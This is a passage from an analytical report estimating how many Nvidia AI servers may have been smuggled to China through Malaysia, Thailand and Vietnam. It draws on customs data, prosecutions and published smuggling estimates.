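Singapore's government asked Malaysia and the United States to help find where the servers in its $390 million fraud case went after reaching Malaysia, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore charged another executive in November 2026 over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips.

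US prosecutors have described a route through Malaysia more directly in two cases. In one, in Florida, they allege that two men used a fake property company in Tampa as a front for sending Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100 chips, a 2020 model, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. US authorities disrupted two further attempts involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

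In the other case, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with illegally shipping tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. According to The Straits Times, they allegedly sent the chips from a company in El Monte, California, through shipping and freight-forwarding firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

In these cases, prosecutors allege a seller, a route and a destination in China. Invoices and shipping records can support each step, and a court can test that evidence. If the prosecutors are right, people did use Malaysia to divert chips, but we can infer little from a few hundred GPUs about the billions of dollars of hardware that arrived from Taiwan.

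### What the cases add up to

Adding up the public cases in the table does not give a minimum amount of diversion, because the table values Megaspeed's missing GPUs and the Florida chips at $34,000 each, which is probably too much for A100s. It also includes the Chinese company Sharetronic, whose servers, unlike Megaspeed's missing GPUs, were traced to China, but how they got there is unknown.

| Case | Value | Connection with Malaysia | Evidence that the hardware reached China |
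|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | None shown; buyer in Bangkok | Alleged in an indictment |
| Megaspeed's missing GPUs | $1.7 billion | Imported there or into Indonesia | None that accounts for the whole gap |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million | Sent there from Singapore | None; final destination unknown |
| Sharetronic | $92 million | Unknown | Chinese tax invoices |
| California case | Tens of millions | Alleged route | Alleged by prosecutors |
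| Airport seizures | $25 million | Found in the free zone | None; customs stopped them |
| Florida case | Up to $14 million | Alleged route | Alleged by prosecutors |
| Gigabyte system | $2.4 million to $6 million | Sold to a customer there | Matching serial numbers |

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* cites invoice records from China's tax authority showing that the Chinese company Sharetronic acquired about 300 Supermicro and Dell servers and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen. Every chip configuration the servers could have had was subject to US export controls at the time. The invoices are good evidence that Sharetronic had the servers, but they don't identify the original seller, so it is unclear whether any of the servers came through Malaysia.

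The cases total about $4.8 billion. Leaving out the Supermicro case, because Company-1 is in Thailand, reduces the total to about $2.3 billion. Megaspeed's missing GPUs and the Singapore servers account for nearly all of that, and nobody has shown that they left Malaysia for China. Without them, the total is around $200 million. Also excluding Sharetronic's servers, which have no known Malaysian connection, and the seized servers, which never arrived, leaves roughly $40 million to $110 million.

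Most of that remainder comes from the California and Florida cases. American companies allegedly shipped those chips, so Taiwan's exports to Malaysia wouldn't include them. This leaves the Gigabyte system as the only hardware in the table that was probably part of that trade and has a documented link to both Malaysia and China.

So the true total could be lower than $4.8 billion. Some of the accused may be acquitted, and some of the missing servers may be found in a warehouse. The cases may also overlap. For instance, if Gigabyte's unnamed customer was part of the Megaspeed group, the Shanghai rack could be one of the missing items, and the total would include it twice. Adding the cases to the $3.2 billion gap in customs records could also cause double counting, since a diverted server could easily be in both.

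The true total could also be higher than this sum, which only includes hardware that someone noticed. Reporters found the Gigabyte system because they obtained documents from inside China, and Gigabyte only announced its trace after they published. C4ADS searched shipment records and found only $13.4 million of restricted GPUs going through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, but its search missed anything exporters had not named openly. David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut that most investigations take years and that current ones may not lead to indictments for several more. A server that left Malaysia in 2025 might therefore first appear in a court record in 2028 or later.

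Nobody knows what share of smuggled servers is caught, so the number that got through undetected is uncertain. If customs officers stopped one in ten of the servers smuggled through the airport, the 102 they seized in 2026 would imply that about 900 others got through, worth roughly $230 million at the same average value. If they stopped one in a hundred, about 10,000 got through, worth $2.5 billion.

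## The same checks for Thailand and Vietnam

Thailand imported more computer hardware from Taiwan than Malaysia did in 2023, and nearly as much in 2024. Factories in Thailand probably built about half of it into servers for export. Subtracting these exports and an allowance for Thai data centres leaves between zero and $2.8 billion of the two years' imports unexplained. Vietnam's trade in laptop parts makes a similar calculation very difficult, but investigators have traced restricted GPUs through the country to China.

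### What Taiwan and the United States shipped

Thailand's own import records are the best starting point. The National Statistical Office's *Statistical Yearbook Thailand 2025* (2025) lists imports of "computers and accessories" by country. The table converts the values at 35 baht to the dollar and puts them next to the wider series of Taiwan's exports to Malaysia.

| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) |
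|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand: computers from Taiwan | 0.10 | 1.78 | 3.95 | 3.1 to 4.9 |
| Thailand: computers from the United States | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.14 | – |
| Malaysia: server hardware from Taiwan | 0.82 | 1.28 | 4.88 | 9.7 to 19.3 |

The Thai and Malaysian rows don't cover quite the same goods. World's Top Exports' *Thailand's Top 10 Imports* lists $8.4 billion of computers for 2024 and another $3.9 billion of computer parts. The yearbook's total for all countries that year, $8.7 billion, is close to the figure for computers alone, and both rose by a little over half in 2024. The Thai figures therefore probably leave out GPU boards that importers declared as parts, while the Malaysian series seems to include them. If Taiwan supplied 45% of the parts, as it did of the computers, including them would raise Thailand's 2024 figure to about $5.7 billion, more than Malaysia's. The Thai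 figures also include laptops and disk drives, but Thailand probably buys most of its laptops from China.

The 2025 estimate comes from Taiwan's total exports to Thailand, which grew by 8.15% to NT$401.7 billion ($12.8 billion), according to Taiwan News. If computers accounted for all of the increase of about $1 billion, computer exports reached $4.9 billion. If all other exports grew by 23.4%, the rate used earlier for Malaysia, computer exports fell to $3.1 billion. Taiwan's total exports to Malaysia grew by 89.6% in the same year, so the two countries' imports from Taiwan diverged in 2025.

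Growth rates are available for 2026, but there is no usable total for servers. Thailand's imports of computers and components were 12.8% higher in January than a year earlier, according to Trading Economics' *Thailand Imports Hit Record Peak* (2026). Imports of "circuit boards" rose by 197.9%. Most of that increase was probably in chips rather than GPU boards, because the Thai commerce ministry's term for the category appears in the statistical yearbook as "electronic integrated circuits". Imports of all goods rose by 35.6% from January to May, according to the ministry's trade policy office, TPSO (2026). KResearch (2026), the research arm of a Thai bank, attributes part of April's 45% increase to investment in AI and data centres and part to energy prices.

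The table has no row for Vietnam. Taiwan's trade administration records exports to Vietnam under the same codes, but nobody seems to have compiled them as Heim and @kakashiii111 did for Malaysia.

Thailand's surge also began early. Its computer imports from Taiwan grew 17-fold in 2023, and most of that growth probably came before the expanded US controls took effect with six weeks left in the year. The October 2022 controls could still have played a part, since they were already keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China.

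Thailand imports few chips directly from the United States, and Thai officials have taken some comfort from that. Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business newspaper, quotes the commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, as saying that the US supplies 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports. According to the same article, the US share is 6% to 7% for the customs codes named in the new US rule. Neither percentage measures Thailand's exposure, because the US rules also apply to Nvidia chips that arrive inside Taiwanese servers. The minister acknowledged that the import share was not enough to judge the effect, since the rule also covers renting out computing power.

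### How much Thai factories exported

Quanta Computer of Taiwan and Celestica of Canada build servers in Thailand. Seagate and Western Digital make disk drives there, and drives have long dominated the country's computer exports. TrendEconomy's *Annual International Trade Statistics by Country (HS)* shows that Thailand exported $8.21 billion of storage in 2023, or 80% of its exports under heading 8471. It exported $1.09 billion of processing units under 8471.50, the code for complete servers.

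Servers have since become more important. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), a Japanese think tank, says Thailand's main computer exports to the United States are AI servers (8471.50) and storage. The International Monetary Fund ranks Thailand among the world's four largest exporters of AI-related hardware, with Taiwan, Malaysia and South Korea, according to Thailand NOW's *IMF ranks Thailand among elite exporters for AI hardware*.

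The yearbook's export tables show when sales picked up. This category seems to be wider than the import category and to include parts.

| Thai exports of computers and accessories, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.4 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| China | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Hong Kong | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| All countries | 17.4 | 14.4 | 20.9 |

In 2023 Thailand's computer exports fell by $3 billion while its imports from Taiwan rose by $1.7 billion. Falling disk-drive sales could have hidden growth in server exports, but the $1.09 billion limits how many servers Thailand can have exported under their own code. In 2024 exports to the United States rose by $3.2 billion, more than the $2.2 billion rise in imports from Taiwan.

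The deduction is the same as for Malaysia, except that it can include ordinary servers, because the import figures include them too. Thailand imported $6.0 billion of computers from Taiwan and the United States in 2023 and 2024 combined. All three cases start from the $1.09 billion of server exports in 2023 and differ in how much of the 2024 growth in American sales is attributed to servers.

| Case | Share of the 2024 growth that was servers | Server exports over two years | Imported share of price | Imports explained | Left over |
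|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | $2.2 billion | 70% | $1.5 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Middle | Half | $3.8 billion | 80% | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| High | All | $5.3 billion | 90% | $4.8 billion | $1.2 billion |

Exports probably explain more of the imports in 2025. A chart in TPSO's year-end figures shows computer exports growing 51.5%, apparently for the full year, which would add about $10.8 billion. If only a third of that increase was servers, and imported hardware made up 80% of their price, those servers contained $2.9 billion of imported hardware. Adding the middle case's $2.1 billion for 2024 makes $5.0 billion, slightly more than the highest estimate of what Taiwan shipped in 2025. In that case, Thai plants must also have used some boards declared as parts.

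Other evidence points towards American customers. SCB EIC, the research unit of a Thai bank, reported that Thai computer exports to the United States rose by 84.9% in one month of 2025. By December, electronics exports to the United States were up 114% and those to Mexico were up 123%, according to figures that appear to be SCB EIC's. These destinations fit servers bound for American data centres much better than they fit a trade that mainly diverts servers to China.

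### Whether Thai data centres could hold the rest

Reuters' *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that Thailand had 42 data centres with 3,400 megawatts of IT load and investment of about 750 billion baht ($22.2 billion) as of February 2026. The 3,400 megawatts almost certainly covers projects at every stage, including those that the Board of Investment, Thailand's investment agency, has approved but nobody has built, since it is more than three times the combined load of all data centres in Malaysia. The headline of Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) also describes the 750 billion baht as a pipeline.

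The price of servers supports this reading. At $30 million of eight-H100 servers per megawatt of IT load, $22.2 billion would equip about 740 megawatts, even if none of it went to buildings. So either most of the 3,400 megawatts is planned for later, or the investment total leaves out the tenants' hardware.

Malaysian power use gives a rough estimate of how much of the Thai capacity was running. In March 2026 Malaysian data centres used about 13% of the power that projects had secured, or 3% of the total for all planned projects. The same ratios would put Thailand at 430 or 106 megawatts. If AI servers drew half of that power, Thai data centres could hold $6.5 billion of H100 servers at the first ratio and $1.6 billion at the second.

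The larger capacity would account for everything left over from 2023 and 2024. The smaller would leave $1.4 billion unexplained in the middle export case and $2.8 billion in the low one. There is no good reason to prefer either ratio. Both capacity figures are for early 2026, when the halls also had to hold any servers that stayed in Thailand in 2025. A Thai equivalent of TNB's quarterly electricity readings would narrow this range more than further trade data would.

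The Supermicro indictment involves $2.5 billion of servers, and the reported buyer was in Bangkok. Those servers would account for nearly all of the amount at the top of the range, but BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* dates the alleged scheme to 2024 and 2025 and includes Malaysia among the scheme's routes.

Chinese companies may account for a good part of the local demand. The head of the Board of Investment, Narit Therdsteerasukdi, played down the effect of the November 2026 rule, saying that Thailand's main digital investors are American. Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026) reports that he named Google, Microsoft and Amazon's AWS. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report that TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is Chinese, invested $24.61 billion in Thailand in 2026, more than the February total for all 42 data centres. However, the rule's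 exemption for recommendation systems could cover much of what TikTok runs.

Regional estimates are imprecise. *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (Thailand Business News, 2026) puts the China-linked share of South-East Asia's data-centre capacity at roughly 32% to 63%. That range is consistent with the industry estimate of half for Malaysia, but it could also be consistent with most of Thailand's capacity serving American companies.

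### Vietnam's factories and the effect of licensing

Vietnam's electronics assembly industry is larger than Thailand's but does different work. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Compal and Wistron run plants in the north. Daiwa Institute of Research finds that Vietnam's computer exports to the United States are mostly laptops (8471.30) and assembled circuit boards (8473.30), such as motherboards and memory modules. The manufacturers import components, assemble them into circuit boards or laptops, and ship the finished products.

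This trade makes the parts code almost useless for finding GPUs. Suppose Vietnam imports $10 billion of computer parts in a year, of which $100 million are GPU boards. A 1% error in the estimate for laptop parts would be about as large as all the GPU imports. The other two codes used for Malaysia, 8471.50 and 8471.80, would be much cleaner, because neither should contain laptops or motherboards. A Vietnamese balance would best start with Taiwan's exports to Vietnam under those two codes.

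It is also unclear whether the servers were installed in Vietnam. Its data-centre stock is smaller than Malaysia's or Thailand's, but a few new halls would be enough to hold several hundred million dollars of imported servers. Ten megawatts of IT load would support $300 million of H100 servers.

US licensing probably held down GPU volumes in Vietnam. After November 2023 a cloud company could usually avoid the paperwork and delay of a licence by choosing Johor or Bangkok over Hanoi. Resellers who planned to send servers to China had even more reason to avoid Vietnam, since a licence application discloses the buyer's name to US officials.

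But there could be reasons besides licensing. BIS presumed approval for most buyers in Vietnam, and Johor's land and power would have attracted data centres anyway. Annual totals after 2023 can't separate these explanations, because they would all push investment in the same direction.

The first ten months of 2023 are a fairer test because suppliers could then ship to Vietnam and Thailand on the same terms. Thailand's computer imports from Taiwan were probably already rising fast in that period. If Vietnam's server imports stayed flat in those months, something other than licensing was keeping them low. If they rose with Thailand's and then stopped rising after November, the licence requirement would be the obvious explanation.

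Licensing did not stop the trade altogether. While helping *The New York Times* with an investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing data-centre servers from Taiwan, with restricted Nvidia chips named in the trade records. The company had also exported similar hardware. The imports could have been lawful if the supplier had a licence, and the exported machines may not have been the ones it imported.

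### The 50 shipments in *Covert Compute*

*Covert Compute* (C4ADS, September 2026) uses a wider search of Chinese government records, trade data from South-East Asia and corporate records to examine how restricted chips reach China. In the trade data, C4ADS found 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total.

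The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one eight-GPU server. At $34,000 per GPU, the whole sample would contain roughly 390 GPUs. The $13.4 million total combines three countries, so Vietnam's share could be most of it or very little.

AEOW/INPACT's earlier search found six shipments. A logistics firm exported two of them from Malaysia in February and March 2025, labelled "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". The other four presumably went through Vietnam. AEOW/INPACT investigated Elb International, which they identify as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. A legitimate manufacturer with offices around Asia can buy and move GPUs without setting up a front company, which makes such purchases harder to spot.

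C4ADS also checked for restricted chips in China. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, where an outside investigator could easily overlook them.

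The contracts are good evidence of demand, but they don't show what route the chips took. A chip could have reached a Chinese university through Vietnam, from a stock bought before the controls, or from a reseller in another country. One listed example was a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, and ten of the twelve chips in it were RTX 4090 gaming cards. A count of restricted chips can therefore include products with much less computing power than an H100.

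The $13.4 million of traced shipments is less than 0.1% of the server hardware that Malaysia alone received from Taiwan in 2023 to 2025, which was worth between $15.9 billion and $25.5 billion, even if every traced shipment went through Malaysia. It is about as small compared with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips that Epoch AI counted from indictments and press reports by the end of 2025.

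C4ADS's search is better evidence of which routes exist than of how much travels on them. It also found restricted GPUs going through India, which has had little part in the argument about Malaysia. It did not list Thailand among the routes, but it would have missed a scheme that used false labels.

### What Thai records show about exports to China

Comparing customs data with China requires server trade records from both sides. Thailand publishes its exports to China, but only for computers and parts as a whole.

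| Thai exports of computers and parts, billion baht | China | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63.6 | 66.3 |
| 2023 | 42.2 | 56.5 |
| 2024 | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| January to March 2025 | about 45.1 | – |
| January to March 2026 | 43.3 | – |

The annual figures come from Thailand's National Statistical Office and the 2026 figure from The Nation Thailand, which reported a 4% fall from a year earlier. That fall implies about 45 billion baht in the first quarter of 2025, more than twice the quarterly average for 2024.

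The goods behind this jump are much more likely to be disk drives than AI servers, whose export to China would be alarming. Disk drives made up four-fifths of Thailand's exports under heading 8471 in 2023, and Chinese data centres need them whatever chips they use. If servers made up the same share of exports to China in 2024 as they did of Thailand's total in 2023, about 11%, they would have been worth roughly $240 million.

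The check for Thailand still lacks China's recorded imports of servers from Thailand under code 8471.50. If these were several times the exports to China that Thailand recorded, as was the case for Malaysia, Thailand would deserve the same suspicion. The check for Vietnam needs both Vietnam's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Vietnam. It should leave out the parts code, because legitimate trade in motherboards between Vietnamese and Chinese factories would hide any GPU boards.

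Exports of computers to Hong Kong fell in both 2023 and 2024 while Taiwan's shipments to Thailand soared. This is slight evidence against a large, openly declared trade through Hong Kong, but it does little to rule out smugglers declaring servers as something else or exporting them to a third country first.

### Why Malaysia draws most of the suspicion

The size of Malaysia's imports explains part of the suspicion, but only from 2025 on. Taiwan shipped Malaysia $4.7 billion of server hardware in March and April 2025, more than Thailand's total for 2024. Malaysia's computer exports to the United States didn't grow nearly enough to account for these imports, while Thailand's exports have risen roughly in step with its imports.

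There are also more public cases involving Malaysia. Megaspeed's imports and the Shanghai rack are both linked to Malaysian companies or addresses, and customs officers have seized servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials suspect a smuggling network of using the country as a transit hub.

Some of the difference may come from how closely people have examined each country's trade. Heim's post drew wide attention to Malaysia's figures in April 2025, and Juniewicz then compared Malaysia's records with China's. Thailand's computer imports from Taiwan were larger than Malaysia's in 2023 and nearly as large in 2024, but received little of this attention. Malaysia's seizures also show that its officers were inspecting cargo, and a country that didn't inspect cargo would find less smuggling. BIS evidently considers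 Thailand risky too, since its November 2026 rule put Thailand in the same high-risk group as Malaysia.

### Whether trade moved after Malaysia's permit

If Malaysia's export permit of July 2025 had pushed smugglers into Thailand, more servers should have gone from Taiwan to Thailand in the second half of the year. The evidence is mixed. SCB EIC reported that Thailand's imports accelerated in September 2025, particularly those from China and Taiwan. But imports of computers and components were 11.1% lower in December than a year earlier, according to Trading Economics' *Thailand Import Growth at Over 3-Year High*. Taiwan's total exports to Thailand grew so slowly over the whole year that they were unlikely to have included several billion dollars of new server trade, unless sales of other goods fell.

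Thailand's imports surged in 2026. Kaohoon International's *KKPS Highlights Thailand’s Exports Surge in January, Led by Electronics and AI* reports that KKPS, a broker, attributes January's increase to rerouted trade and foreign investment. KKPS also ties much of the export growth to transshipment. Most of the rerouted trade was probably bound for the United States, since US tariffs gave manufacturers a reason to send goods through Thailand, and declared computer exports to China fell slightly in the first quarter. The transshipment could also reflect smuggling, but tariffs are a more ordinary explanation.

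A large shift to Thailand in 2025 therefore looks unlikely, though a few hundred million dollars of servers could have moved there without changing these totals much. It is unclear whether a large shift to Vietnam took place. Vietnam's licence requirement made it a poor substitute for Malaysia for lawful buyers, but someone prepared to lie to Malaysian customs might also lie on a US licence application, or import servers under a false description.

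The new US licence requirement will make trade data from late 2026 harder to interpret. Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026) also reports that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other partners in November to suspend deliveries of its advanced AI servers. A Thai industry source told The Nation Thailand, in *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), that Chinese cloud companies in Thailand might switch to Chinese-made chips. Thai imports of Nvidia servers could therefore fall sharply whether or not any of them had been going on to China.

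## How large the diverted share could be

A middle estimate is that smugglers diverted $1.9 billion, or about a tenth, of the server hardware that Taiwan shipped to Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. The plausible range is $160 million to $5.2 billion, or 1% to 36% of the imports. It is wide mainly because it is unclear how much of the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records consists of smuggled servers.

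### From the customs gap to a range

The gap that Juniewicz found is $3.2 billion over the two years. Taiwan shipped Malaysia $14.6 billion to $24.2 billion of server hardware in the same period, so the gap equals 13% to 22% of the imports. That would be the diverted share only if smugglers had moved everything in the gap and nothing outside it, and if Chinese importers had valued each server as the Taiwanese exporter did. A better estimate corrects for all three:

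**diverted hardware = customs gap × smuggled share ÷ markup × (1 + hidden ratio)**

The smuggled share is the part of the gap made up of illegally shipped hardware. The markup is a server's declared value in China divided by its value when it left Taiwan. The hidden ratio is the value of diverted hardware outside the gap for every dollar inside it. Hidden hardware would include a server that the Chinese importer correctly declared as Taiwanese, or one that smugglers mislabelled in both countries.

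| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled share of the gap | 10% | 50% | 81% |
| Markup | 2 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Hidden ratio | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Diverted hardware | $0.16 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Share of imports, if they were $24.2 billion | 1% | 8% | 21% |
| Share of imports, if they were $14.6 billion | 1% | 13% | 36% |

The low case assumes that resale through Singapore, mismatched codes and free zones explain nearly all of the gap. It stays above zero because of the US prosecutions and the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai. The high case subtracts from the gap only the $600 million that ordinary differences in record-keeping could explain. The middle figure of 50% is a judgement. The gap is too large to be noise, but nobody has ruled out lawful resale.

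If importers declared the goods at twice the US price, $3.2 billion in Chinese records would correspond to $1.6 billion of Malaysia's imports. The middle case assumes that resellers inside China took most of the markup after the goods cleared customs.

The balance of imports is compatible with all three cases, including the high one, but doesn't require any diversion. The highest import total and the lowest estimate of lawful exports leave about $13 billion of hardware unaccounted for, if AI servers make up only half of the new data-centre load. Assumptions that attribute more of the imports to lawful exports and local data centres leave nothing over.

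### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. It uses $19.4 billion, the midpoint of the two import totals, except in the last row.

| Input changed | Range | Diverted share of imports |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled share of the gap | 10% to 81% | 2% to 16% |
| Hidden ratio | 0 to 1 | 7% to 13% |
| Markup | 2 to 1 | 6% to 12% |
| Total imports | $24.2 billion to $14.6 billion | 8% to 13% |

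The estimate of the diverted share depends most on how much of the gap was smuggled. Better import figures for 2025 would improve that estimate much less, even though the two import estimates for that year differ by a factor of two.

The hidden ratio has the least evidence behind it, and a wider range would increase its effect on the estimate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of diverted chips. If the customs gap also captured only a quarter, the hidden ratio would be 3 and the middle estimate would rise to $5.1 billion. The gap probably captures more than that, since shipments enter the trade statistics without being investigated, but the true value could still exceed $5.2 billion.

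### Why the cases can't be added to the gap

The customs gap, the count of missing GPUs and the values in US indictments shouldn't be added together, because they can include the same machines. Suppose a cloud company in Johor sends 10,000 GPUs, worth $340 million, to Shenzhen. China records them as imports from Malaysia, so they add to the customs gap. Nvidia's inspectors can't find them in Johor, so they also count as missing. If US prosecutors charge the seller, the same GPUs appear in an indictment. Adding the three figures would give $1.02 billion, three times what the GPUs are worth.

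The actual customs gap, Megaspeed's missing GPUs and the Singapore fraud case add up to about $5.3 billion. This is close to the high case but doesn't independently support it. If the missing GPUs and the Singapore servers all went to China and all appear in the gap, the three total only $3.2 billion.

*What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) relays a larger allegation, reported by The Information, that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies. These companies allegedly moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how much of that hardware went through Malaysia, but if all of it did in 2024 and 2025, it would equal 31% to 51% of the imports and exceed the high case.

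The allegation comes from two people who know her, and Grunewald notes that it is unclear how much of it overlaps with Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. The $7.5 billion can't go into a Malaysian total without a route or dates, but it is a good reason to suspect the high case could be too low.

### How Epoch AI estimated all smuggling into China

Epoch AI published its worldwide estimate in April 2026, using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. It combined two estimates, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains (diversion) and one of chips on sale inside China (resale). In principle the two should agree, because smugglers have to both divert and resell every chip.

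The diversion estimate starts from public allegations covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of that computing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went to China. The indictment explicitly mentions only $510 million worth going there, but it also says that the buyer, Company-1, couldn't store or use most of what it ordered. Grunewald adds that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, in a country with a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI's estimate ranges from none of the 50,000 missing GPUs being diverted to all of them.

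The simulation then discounts the total by about 20% for inaccurate reports and divides it by the share of diversion that investigators detect. The median detection rate is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. Epoch AI based this estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects better detection than for drug smuggling because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

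A hand calculation with the midpoints of these assumptions comes close to the simulation's results:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All the allegations | 282,000 |
| Counting three-quarters of Supermicro's chips and half of Megaspeed's | 191,000 |
| After the 20% discount | 153,000 |
| Total if investigators detect 80% | 191,000 |
| Total if they detect 25% | 612,000 |
| Total if they detect 10% | 1.53 million |

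The simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone reproduces almost the whole range, so the details of the cases have little effect on its width. One of Epoch AI's notes gives the maximum detection rate as 60% instead of 80%, but 60% would raise the low end of the estimate to about 255,000, which doesn't match the published 180,000.

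The resale estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned sales of the H20 and the *Financial Times* found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. It then adds chips that bypass the vendors, which it puts at about 18% of the total. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

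The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate, which might suggest a median nearer to 530,000, but it explains that averaging random draws from two lopsided distributions raises the median and narrows the range. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. The estimates partly rely on the same cases and press reports, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater than the published range suggests.

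### How the other estimates compare

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate for 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gave a median of about 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had estimated a 50% chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024. They raised their estimate about elevenfold because of later reporting.

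The model described in a summary published by CNAS has two kinds of smuggler. Shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and send them on. Real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large numbers directly from server makers and re-exporting some of them. The second kind would be hard to detect in Malaysia, because the company could show an inspector real servers in a data centre.

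Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, although Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could also have been advertising the same stock. The paper states that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a model whose range starts at 10,000.

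ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran a new simulation for 2025. When the Supermicro charges became public, that one case raised the median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

| Median estimate, with 90% range | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
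| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total to the end of 2025, H100-equivalents | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's number, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on CNAS's method. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because Epoch AI assumes about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful B200 and B300.

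ChinaTalk's median estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad is about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its figure for smuggling. It considers the rental estimate the most uncertain part of its count. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide roughly a third of China's computing power, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 16%. Part of the gap is due to rented capacity, which Epoch AI leaves out. Excluding it from ChinaTalk's total raises the smuggled share to 25%.

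### What share Malaysia would have to carry

Epoch AI's median for the two years is about 466,000 physical chips. At Megaspeed's average price of $34,000 per GPU, they would be worth $15.8 billion. Comparing that with the three Malaysian cases gives the share of all smuggling that went through Malaysia:

| Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling | Value at $34,000 a chip | Malaysia, low case | Malaysia, middle case | Malaysia, high case |
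|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end, 211,000 chips | $7.2 billion | 2% | 26% | 72% |
| Median, 466,000 chips | $15.8 billion | 1% | 12% | 33% |
| High end, 1,086,000 chips | $36.9 billion | Under 1% | 5% | 14% |

Malaysia can't have been the route for all $15.8 billion of diverted hardware in the median estimate, because the balance leaves only $13 billion unaccounted for even on unfavourable assumptions. Half would be $7.9 billion, or 33% to 54% of the country's server imports. That is possible only if much more diverted hardware is missing from the customs gap than the high case assumes.

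If Epoch AI's median is right, smugglers probably moved at least two-thirds of the chips, worth more than $10 billion, through other places. The Supermicro case, with its buyer in Bangkok, would account for up to $2.5 billion of that. Nobody has publicly traced anything close to the rest. Either other routes are very large and mostly undetected, or Epoch AI's worldwide median is too high.

Epoch AI's list of cases also suggests that Malaysia's share is limited. Megaspeed's missing GPUs make up 32% of the chips on the list, or 39% of the computing capacity.

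### What each side has argued

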